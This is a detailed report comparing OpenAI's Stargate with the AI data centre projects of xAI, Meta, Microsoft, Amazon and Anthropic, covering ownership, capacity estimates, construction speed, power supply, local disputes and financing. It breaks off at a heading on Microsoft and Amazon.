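# Stargate compared with the AI data centre projects of xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic

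## What the six projects are, and who owns and uses them

Stargate is a programme to build AI data centres for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in January 2025 with SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, at an announced cost of $500 billion. The other five AI data centre projects, all in the United States, are Colossus in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company xAI began; Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana; Microsoft's Fairwater sites; Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana; and a $50 billion plan by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with the cloud company Fluidstack.

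The chips in these data centres are used for training and inference. A training run produces or improves a model, and inference uses an existing model to answer users. A campus is one or more neighbouring buildings with the same chip owner or operator, and it counts as a single site.

Several companies are usually involved in one campus. At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. A newspaper can therefore correctly call the site Crusoe's, Oracle's or OpenAI's, and this causes much of the confusion about who is ahead in data centres.

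### Stargate: the company, the sites and the brand

SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with OpenAI, describes a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm owned by the Abu Dhabi government. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. Oracle was also a technology partner, alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm. The company is a Delaware firm legally named Stargate LLC. According to early press reports, SoftBank and OpenAI each held 40%.

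The January statement contains no power figure. The second target, 10 gigawatts (GW), appears in later texts. OpenAI (2025) wrote in September of a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment", and *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) gives 2029 as the original deadline for securing that capacity. Not all of the money was for new projects, as S&P Global (2025) noted that the first $100 billion reportedly included Abilene, where construction had already begun.

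There is little sign that Stargate LLC ever became a working company. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that Oracle's Larry Ellison acknowledged in March 2025 that the venture had signed no contracts. It also describes Abilene as a project of Oracle and OpenAI outside the venture. That summer the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had still closed no deal and had cut its plans for the year to one small data centre, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*, which adds that SoftBank holds the trademark to the Stargate name.

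By February 2026 the venture had still hired no staff and was developing no data centres, three people involved told The Information, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favour of separate deals with Oracle and others, after the partners had failed for months to agree on who would control the sites. By then OpenAI was describing Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to EMSNow's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*.

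Most of this comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances. But the reports agree with one another over more than a year, and they fit the fact that every Stargate campus has a builder other than the LLC. On this evidence, the LLC owns no campus, employs nobody and funds no construction.

The sites that carry the name are real enough. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven in the United States as of April. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Besides Abilene, the list has these:

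- Shackelford County, Texas, where the developer is Vantage
- Doña Ana County, New Mexico, also known as Project Jupiter, by STACK Infrastructure
- Port Washington, Wisconsin, again by Vantage
- Saline Township, Michigan, by Related Digital
- Milam County, Texas, by SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary
- Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn run a factory for AI servers and data centre equipment

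Based on company announcements from 2025, Epoch AI expected Oracle to own the chips at five of the seven sites and SoftBank to own them at the other two, Milam County and Lordstown. The expectation about Oracle still holds. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user in July 2026. The expectation about SoftBank looks doubtful.

Lordstown may get no data centre at all. The city has banned new ones, and Baxtel, a data centre directory, now expects the former car plant to make equipment instead. It is unclear who will own the chips at Milam County, though the site's lease and customer list suggest it won't be SoftBank. In January 2026, OpenAI chose SB Energy to build and operate the site (OpenAI, 2026). According to Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate*, SB Energy owns the land and both buildings, and an OpenAI affiliate leases the buildings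 for 15 years on a triple-net lease, paying the taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as the rent. A tenant that leases a whole building in this way often brings its own machines. SB Energy's prospectus, quoted in Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026), lists OpenAI as the customer at Milam County and SoftBank as the customer at Cosmos, a different Texas campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* still named SoftBank as chip owner in July 2026, but that may only repeat the 2025 announcement.

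OpenAI also uses the name for much more than these seven places. In September 2025 it was already counting its projects with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, towards Stargate's total. In April 2026 OpenAI declared the 10 GW target met. It had signed contracts for that much capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), but most of it did not yet exist. Two of the ten gigawatts came from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. By then, Bloomberg was calling the project a "catchall brand".

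The largest lease came later, in August, when OpenAI agreed to take about 8 GW at the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium plant (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, with Nvidia's backing (SB Energy, 2026). If the partners finish it, the campus will be about as large as the seven Stargate sites combined.

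It also changes what OpenAI rents. At Abilene OpenAI rents computing from Oracle, chips included, while in Pike County and at Milam it rents a powered building, so it has more say over what goes inside. While the Ohio deal was still being negotiated, The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) called it a first step towards OpenAI controlling its own infrastructure instead of renting from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. By December OpenAI was discussing whether to install about 300 megawatts (MW) of chips of its own design in a data centre it will lease from SB Energy, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips*.

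### The other five projects

xAI built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, to train and run its Grok models. There are two campuses, Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and the combined firm's AI business, SpaceXAI, now owns both. It no longer keeps them for itself. In May it let Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and a few weeks later it agreed to supply Google with a further 110,000 chips. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, likened the company to a property trust with an AI developer attached. That was partly a joke, but the record of users bears it out: Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an entry from August, names Anthropic and Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, alongside SpaceXAI.

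Hyperion is Meta's campus in Richland Parish, in rural north-eastern Louisiana. Meta announced the site in December 2024, and Mark Zuckerberg introduced the name in July 2025. The campus is for training and running Meta's own models. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) described Hyperion and Microsoft's Wisconsin project as among the first multi-gigawatt plans from the big cloud and internet companies, whose data centres had until then been no larger than a few hundred megawatts.

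Microsoft's Fairwater is a family of AI data centres linked by a dedicated network so that distant sites can work together. The first is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and a second is in Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists Microsoft as the chip owner and both OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users. That guess is reasonable, because Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing before Stargate and remains a large one.

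Project Rainier is Amazon's programme to supply computing to Anthropic, in which Amazon is also a large investor. Its main campus is at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Rainier runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, unlike the projects that rely on Nvidia. Epoch AI expects the next buildings to hold Trainium2's successor, Trainium3.

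In November 2025, Anthropic promised $50 billion for data centres in Texas and New York under a plan with Fluidstack. The sites would be built to Anthropic's requirements, but the company named only the states, not the campuses. One candidate is Lake Mariner in western New York, where the owner, the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf, had agreed in August 2025 to lease space to Fluidstack. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists an "Anthropic Lake Mariner" with Google's TPU v7 chips, and records a large addition there at the end of October 2026. The state, tenant and user all match the plan. However, Epoch AI does not assign the campus to it, and Anthropic also obtains TPUs under separate arrangements with Google, so Lake Mariner's place in the $50 billion plan is probable but unconfirmed. The Texas site is even harder to identify.

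The table sets the six side by side as of late 2026.

| Project | Builder | Chip owner | Chip type | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (US sites) | Crusoe at Abilene; Vantage, STACK, Related Digital and SB Energy elsewhere | Oracle at five sites; open at Milam County | Nvidia B200 and B300 at Abilene | OpenAI |
| Colossus 1 and 2 | xAI, now SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | Nvidia, including B200 and B300 at Colossus 2 | Anthropic at both; Cursor and SpaceXAI at Colossus 2; Google (campus unconfirmed) |
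| Hyperion | Meta | Meta | Unconfirmed | Meta |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Microsoft | Nvidia B200 | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Project Rainier (New Carlisle) | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon Trainium2 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's plan with Fluidstack | Fluidstack and partners | Unconfirmed | Google TPU v7, if Lake Mariner belongs to it | Anthropic |

Anthropic appears in three of the six rows and OpenAI probably in two. Anthropic now uses a good part of what SpaceXAI has built, so comparing "Stargate" with "Colossus" is not the same as comparing OpenAI with xAI. Microsoft's projects also overlap with OpenAI's. Microsoft took over the lease OpenAI had intended to take at Narvik in Norway and will rent the capacity back to OpenAI. It has also taken the plot next to Stargate's Abilene campus, where OpenAI had given up an expansion. That plot counts as a separate campus because it has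 a different operator, although the two will look like one from the air.

The users column is also the most likely to go out of date, because users can change far faster than the owners of buildings and chips. Alderson points out that either side can end the Anthropic and Google agreements with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Companies describe the size of a campus by its electrical power, but some report IT power and others report facility power. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware alone. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overhead, and is usually 20 to 50% higher.

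Figures for both IT power and facility power are in use for Abilene. Each of its eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power, for a total of 824 MW, the figure given in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. This is consistent with what Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors in September 2026, that six buildings with 618 MW made up 75% of the total. The familiar figure of 1.2 GW is facility power for the same eight buildings. The overhead is about 46%, near the top of the usual range. Epoch AI assumes a similar overhead at Shackelford County, where Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT power and Epoch AI estimates 2 GW for the whole facility. Epoch AI attributes this to the hot Texas summer and a closed-loop cooling system, which saves water but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling.

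The Ohio lease shows the same gap. Headlines called PORTS-Pike a 10 GW campus, but the lease is for about 8 GW of IT power. The 10 GW is the new energy supply that OpenAI promised for the campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). SpaceX's figures, if anything, are too low. The "compute power" in its stock market filing seems to cover only the servers that hold the chips, so Epoch AI counts the filing's 210 MW for the first part of Colossus 2 as 239 MW of IT power.

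Mixing these measures can reverse a ranking. Abilene looks larger than Colossus 2 if its 1.2 GW is compared with Colossus 2's 946 MW of IT power, but Colossus 2 has more IT power.

Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because some chips compute more per watt than others. Epoch AI therefore also converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The conversion compares the chips' peak rates for 8-bit operations, a fast, low-precision form of arithmetic that suits much AI work. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of these per second. The 50,000 Nvidia chips in Abilene's first building equal 127,000 H100e, or roughly 2.5 per chip. Real workloads always run below these peak rates.

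The result depends on the chip count, which can be off by a factor of two. Abilene uses Nvidia's GB200, a module with two AI chips. heise online took the figure of 50,000 per building to mean modules and arrived at 800,000 chips for the whole campus, while Epoch AI took it to mean chips, which gives 400,000. The electricity supply fits Epoch AI's reading better. A supply of 103 MW allows 50,000 chips about 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the surrounding processors and networking. With 100,000 chips it would allow barely 1 kilowatt each, which is less than one such chip can draw by itself.

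Campuses with different chips can rank differently by IT power than by computing capacity. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity in H100e, because Trainium2 performs fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's newer chips.

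## How much capacity each project has, and how fast it was built

The companies publish few capacity figures and do not all measure capacity the same way, so most of what outsiders know about the size of these campuses comes from Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two ways of making these estimates.

One starts from heat. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, and infers from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products how much heat each unit can remove. Then:

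IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The other way starts from the chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The institute trusts the chip-based figure more, but companies seldom disclose a chip count. Without one, it estimates H100e from the IT power, assuming the site uses the kind of chips the owner was buying about three months earlier. Errors in either the power estimate or the assumption about chips can make the H100e figure wrong.

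Epoch AI checks its estimates against company statements and permits, such as air permits that list backup generators and gas turbines. For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The cooling model does not work at New Carlisle because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. At Fairwater Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

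About 80% of the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. For a campus listed at 1,000 MW, that range is about 710 to 1,400 MW. If the errors at two sites are independent and log-normal (a common assumption for errors that multiply), one site's estimate must be about 60% higher than the other's to give a 90% chance that it has more capacity. A lead of 20 to 25% gives only about a 70% chance.

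### Capacity in late 2026

The table gives Epoch AI's newest figures. "Complete" means the point at which every building in the institute's current projection is running.

| Campus | IT power now | H100e now | IT power when complete | H100e when complete | Completion | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 | Early 2027 | Late Nov 2026 (projection: Aug) |
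| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 | March 2028 | 19 Oct 2026 |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Nov 2026 | 1 Nov 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 636 MW | 769,000 | June 2026 | 17 July 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 446,000 | 2,263 MW | 4,528,000 | May 2028 | 25 July 2026 |
| Lake Mariner | 210 MW | 293,000 | 378 MW | 527,000 | March 2027 | 31 Oct 2026 (projection: Aug) |
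| Hyperion | 0 | 0 | 2,064 MW | 5,240,000 | End of 2029 | 27 Nov 2026 |

Colossus 2 has led in power only since November. On 6 November Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, an estimate from the summer. By the end of the month it had raised that estimate to 1,246 MW. That is only 20% more than New Carlisle, so the order of the two is uncertain, and so is New Carlisle's lead over Abilene. Trackers also disagree. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, noted that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, ranked New Carlisle fourth when Epoch AI expected it to be the first to reach a gigawatt. It is much safer to say that all three sites are larger than Fairwater Wisconsin is today.

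Colossus 2 is only the largest campus that Epoch AI knows of. In early December, Epoch AI estimated that its database covers 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%. The power figures are for the most a data centre could draw. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that, because chips sit idle at times and need maintenance.

Abilene's lead over New Carlisle in computing per watt is more certain than their ranking by power, because the chip counts for both sites come from company sources. Abilene's first building has 50,000 Nvidia chips on 103 MW, or about 1,230 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI records that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Those chips ran on about 398 MW, or about 750 H100e per megawatt. Amazon's next chip, Trainium3, should narrow the gap. Epoch AI's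 projection for the 14 buildings still to come assumes that chip and works out at about 1,045 H100e per megawatt.

The same effect explains the very large H100e projections for Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin, which are based on chips more efficient than today's. These H100e projections are less certain than the power projections because the buildings will open years from now, with chips that few customers have installed yet.

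OpenAI no longer plans to expand at Abilene. In September 2025 it planned to add 600 MW near the existing site, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI’s infrastructure platform to open five new data centers* (2025). By April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft had agreed with Crusoe to take the adjacent site, which Epoch AI lists at 900 MW. The two figures may well describe the same plan, since 600 MW of IT power with Abilene's overhead comes to nearly 900 MW of facility power. In a data series from mid-2026, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's first building there to open in September 2027 and the campus to reach 1.5 million H100e that November, 50% more than OpenAI's site.

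The rest of Stargate is at an earlier stage. In April, Epoch AI found that construction had begun at all six of the other American sites, but nothing was running yet. It projected that the seven sites would have more than 9 GW of facility power in total by 2029. Vantage planned to hand over the first building in Shackelford County in late 2026. The New Mexico campus had no finished roofs in June, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,750 MW of IT power at the end of 2028.

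### From cleared land to running chips

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing. It uses company statements for the start of operation where it can. Otherwise, it assumes that a building starts running about 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power is still missing. A difference of a month or two between sites therefore means little.

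Colossus 2 took about 8 months to build, from February to October 2025. Abilene and New Carlisle each took about 16 months and Fairwater Wisconsin 33. The dates in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* imply 30 months for that site, and those in its *Anthropic Lake Mariner* imply just under 12 for Lake Mariner. Meta began clearing land for Hyperion in December 2024, and almost two years later nothing there is running.

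Measuring build time to first operation favours campuses that open in small steps. Lake Mariner's first building had 42 MW of IT power and Abilene's had 103 MW, while Amazon opened seven buildings at New Carlisle with almost 400 MW between them. It is fairer to compare how long each campus took to reach roughly 400 MW, which was 13 months at xAI's Colossus 2, 16 at New Carlisle and 24 at Abilene. xAI's lead over Amazon then widened, as Colossus 2 passed 800 MW in less than 16 months, compared with 25 at New Carlisle and 29 at Abilene.

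xAI saved time by moving into buildings that already stood. Epoch AI dates the start at Colossus 2 from land clearing beside an existing building. At the first Colossus campus xAI converted a former Electrolux factory and had chips running within four months, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Reuse does not explain everything, though. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, report that SpaceX finished a new building at Colossus 2, nicknamed MiniHard, in about five months. They expect another, Gun Range, to take about four.

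Microsoft's slower pace in Wisconsin is at least partly due to changes of plan. It paused the second phase in January 2025. Epoch AI observed from the grading of the land that by May 2026 Microsoft had replaced the original layout of the north-western area with a design for nine buildings. Epoch AI expects the second building to open in February 2027 and the other nine in May 2028.

### Where the electricity comes from

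At several of these campuses, the builders can put up a data centre faster than a utility can supply it with power, and they deal with this in different ways.

xAI generated its own power. It installed gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there, as Epoch AI suggests. The Memphis utility supplied less than 160 MW to the two Colossus campuses together, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), which also reports that Mississippi has upheld an air permit for 41 turbines with a total of 1.2 GW. Batteries help to steady the supply. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* describes a satellite image from July that shows 720 Megapacks, the container-sized batteries that Tesla makes. By November, Knuhtsen and colleagues put the batteries under installation at Colossus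 2 at 5.9 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply a gigawatt for almost six hours.

The campus needs more generators or a much larger grid connection, because the permitted turbines and the city supply would not be enough to run 1,246 MW of IT equipment and its cooling at full load. On 29 November Musk announced that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned power company, would link Colossus 2 to its network at 500 kilovolts and provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Two days later Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the campus was connected. The figure for the size of the link still comes only from Musk. Voltgrid News found no date for the new supply, and no figure from TVA except its board's approval in August of a load of "more than 100" MW. SpaceXAI is to build the lines and transformers, which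 gives it some control over the timing.

Meta is relying on its utility, Entergy, to generate Hyperion's power, and the buildings are being finished before the power plants. Satellite images from September 2026 show three of Hyperion's nine buildings complete, with their cooling nearly finished. But Entergy doesn't expect the two gas plants next to the campus, which total 1,508 MW, to be running until the end of 2028, and a third plant nearby is due in 2029. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* therefore projects 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and the full 2,064 MW a year later. Judging from Entergy's schedule, finished buildings could stand unused for two years, though Meta could shorten the wait if it found temporary power.

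Abilene has used both methods. Epoch AI judged that an existing 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings. Crusoe added a gas plant on the site. A second substation, of 1 GW, looked complete in July 2026, shortly before Oracle delivered the fifth and sixth buildings. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta*, Fairwater Atlanta relies on the grid, which Microsoft considers reliable enough there to do without the usual backup generators.

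The later Stargate sites also differ in how they get their power. Shackelford County is to run on its own gas-fired network, while Port Washington and Saline Township will draw on the grid. Plans for the New Mexico campus changed during construction. In April, Epoch AI listed two gas-fired networks there, but by July it listed up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Epoch AI thinks on-site power probably saves these projects time but makes them more expensive.

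### The turbine lawsuit and local opposition

The civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 over the Southaven turbines that let Colossus 2 start within eight months. They allege that the companies built and ran 27 turbines without the air permits or pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). According to the complaint, the companies installed and operated the turbines between August and December 2025, the period in which the first chips went live. The alleged emissions are more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

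xAI replied that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, that the turbines were "mobile sources" and that private enforcement of this kind was unconstitutional. Judge Debra Brown rejected all three arguments on 30 October, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Eleven days earlier she had turned down an attempt by the US Justice Department to end the case. xAI has also told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, in an effort to have the suit paused. The October rulings only let the case go ahead, and the court has yet to decide whether xAI broke the law.

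Noise is another complaint in Southaven. SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of homes near the site, both to settle the complaints and to house construction workers, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that neither SpaceXAI nor any of eight city officials answered when a local reporter asked about a further building called Spam. Musk then announced on X that Gun Range would be running by the end of November and Spam in December.

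In Louisiana the dispute is over electricity bills. Entergy had assured its customers that Meta would cover the roughly $20 billion cost of Hyperion's power supply. At a hearing on 7 October, an Entergy executive conceded that other customers could pay part of it even if Meta stays for its full 20-year contract, because some plants would still not be paid off. Entergy says the project will save those customers $4 billion over 20 years, but the executive admitted that the savings are not guaranteed, according to Harress. TVA has taken a different approach with Colossus 2, charging large data centres 10% more and making SpaceXAI build the connection.

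Stargate has also met resistance, including a ban on new data centres in Lordstown and local opposition in Saline Township. Water is a common worry, but Epoch AI found that at least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed cooling loops, which do not evaporate water. It is hard to say how much resistance has slowed construction. Opponents in Southaven have not stopped the work there so far. In April, Epoch AI still listed Lordstown as an active Stargate site despite the ban, with a projected capacity of less than 0.3 GW.

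### The forecast of November 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026: New Carlisle in January, Colossus 2 in February, Fairwater Atlanta (a borderline case) in March, Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio in May and Abilene in July. The later estimates are mostly for IT power, but can be converted to facility power using Epoch AI's usual overheads (20% for the large cloud and internet companies, 40% for others) and its figure of 147 MW per building at Abilene.

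On that basis, none of the five met its date. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March, two months late, and Colossus 2 in June, four months late. Abilene had about 880 MW in September and passed 1 GW around the start of November, also about four months late. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus are probably still below 1 GW, since they have 636 and 676 MW of IT power and even a 40% overhead would not bring either up to that level.

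The forecast was better on Colossus 2's computing capacity, predicting 1.4 million H100e for 2026, slightly below the latest estimate. Its date for the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin was a month too early, and Epoch AI has since moved the completion of the campus from September 2027 to May 2028. Hyperion's first phase has slipped from January 2028 to the end of that year. Most of these outcomes are Epoch AI's own estimates, so the check is not fully independent. Still, most of the errors were on the early side, so it would be sensible to add a few months to the completion dates in the table.

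### Construction and announcements

Epoch AI includes a planned campus only once construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. The largest capacity figures in the news may include campuses that don't meet that standard.

OpenAI's lease in Ohio is for about 8 GW of IT power, equal to about half the 15.7 GW at all 99 data centres that Epoch AI covers. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta's Hyperion could grow to 5 GW over several years, but the nine buildings now under construction or complete account for about 2 GW of IT power, or roughly 2.5 GW of total facility power.

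SpaceX has the most ambitious schedule. It now aims for about 13 GW in 2027, up from a target of 10 GW a few months earlier. Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is possible. They count 3.6 GW under construction and say they have identified more than 9 GW in all, some of it at the company's rocket sites in Texas. Their argument depends on building times of four to five months, which SpaceX has achieved for individual buildings. But Colossus 2 added only about 1 GW of IT power in the 13 months after it opened, and the new plan would require adding capacity many times faster, with enough electricity to run it.

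Musk's dates have tended to be too early. On 17 January 2026 he called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster in the world. At the time it had about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, and Epoch AI put its IT power at 239 MW. The campus reached a gigawatt about five months later. A similar delay would push a good part of the 13 GW into 2028, even if SpaceX builds all of it.

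## How each project is paid for

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI campus at about $37.9 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, the 13 GW that SpaceX wants in 2027 would cost nearly $500 billion, if the target refers to IT power. Abilene comes to about $31 billion and Hyperion's nine buildings to about $78 billion. These estimates can't be used to compare how cheaply each company builds, because Epoch AI applies the same cost per gigawatt to every site, whether Amazon fills the buildings with its own chips or Oracle fills them with Nvidia's. Real costs per gigawatt probably vary between sites.

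The financing differs much more from project to project, and so does the question of who loses if demand for AI falls short.

### Stargate's chain of contracts

OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). To supply this computing, Oracle buys chips, and it leases buildings from developers such as Crusoe and Vantage. Lenders finance both Oracle and the developers.

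Oracle is the most exposed company in this chain, because it owes the rent and the price of the chips whether or not OpenAI pays. In *AI Patient Zero*, Dubitsky (2026) counts about $300 billion of binding leases and equipment purchases on top of Oracle's $135 billion of debt. At the end of August, Oracle had $664 billion of signed contracts that it had not yet delivered. It does not disclose OpenAI's share, but Dubitsky estimates 45%, or $299 billion, which is consistent with the reported size of the OpenAI contract. The leases also run longer than the customer contracts, so even if OpenAI pays for all five years, Oracle will need it to renew or will have to find other customers for the same buildings.

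Dubitsky calculates that Oracle would be about $172 billion short if its customers paid 75% of what they have promised. He is a committed critic who has predicted a downgrade to junk since December 2025. The real shortfall would depend on how much spending Oracle could cancel and how much capacity it could rent to others. But lenders have also become more nervous. In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one notch above junk. By mid-November, insuring $100 of Oracle's debt against default cost about $3 a year, up from less than 60 cents twelve months earlier. An $18 billion loan for the New Mexico campus reportedly traded at 90 cents on the dollar.

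Oracle replied on 20 November that it had "secured all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary were wrong. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) notes that the company posted the statement a minute after the US stock markets closed. The money includes $20 billion from selling debt and shares that month, and vendor financing, in which suppliers give their customer credit. Oracle had told investors in October that it would raise no more than $20 billion in new debt and equity through May 2030, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value* (Prior, 2026). Oracle spent $24 billion more cash than it took in during the year to May 2026, and expects a cash surplus of more than $30 billion in the year to May 2029.

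Oracle's forecast of a surplus depends on OpenAI paying its bills. Oracle may well have the money to build, but its own fundraising does not make OpenAI's payments more certain.

With the Stargate joint venture inactive, SoftBank now takes part in the building programme mainly as a landlord, through SB Energy. For the Ohio campus, SB Energy plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, and OpenAI will owe it rent for 20 years. Nvidia has promised to cover OpenAI's payments if OpenAI cannot, for the first 4.25 of the roughly 8 GW. According to press reports that Deutscher cites, Nvidia also agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and nobody else takes the space. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up as much as $105 billion of lost value. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

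Nvidia therefore carries much of the risk in Ohio that Oracle carries at Abilene. It has more cash than Oracle, but if OpenAI gave up a data centre, Nvidia would face losses in a market where it was also selling fewer chips.

### Hyperion's outside owners

Meta sold most of its Hyperion campus to investors long before it could open. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specialises in private lending, owns 80% and Meta owns 20%, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*. Blue Owl holds its share through Beignet, a separate company (a special-purpose vehicle) set up to own the project and borrow for it. This keeps most of the debt out of Meta's accounts.

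The financing came to about $27 billion, nearly all of it in bonds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds. An earlier plan had $26 billion of debt through the bond investor Pimco and up to $3 billion from Blue Owl, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* (2025).

Meta runs the campus and pays rent, which goes to the bondholders. The lease lets Meta leave after four years, so it can exit more easily than if it owned the campus outright. Because such a lease alone would be a poor basis for long-term bonds, Meta also gave a guarantee for the first 16 years of operation when it announced the deal in October 2025. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, it owes the owners a payment up to a fixed cap. Any loss above the cap falls on Blue Owl and then on the bondholders.

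Published cost estimates for Hyperion rose from $10 billion in December 2024 to $50 billion in August 2025, and to more than $200 billion in 2026. Most of the increase probably reflects a larger project, and perhaps the inclusion of chips, rather than overspending. The Next Web links the $200 billion to a campus with 5 GW of computing power, which would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate.

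The $27 billion covers less than a seventh of the larger sum. Much of the rest would be for chips, which Meta is expected to own. When Meta reported its first-quarter results for 2026, it raised its forecast of capital spending for the year to between $125 billion and $145 billion, compared with the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. It sold $25 billion of its own bonds the same day. If demand is lower than expected, Meta's shareholders will lose far more on the chips than the bondholders could lose on the buildings.

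### Microsoft and Amazon

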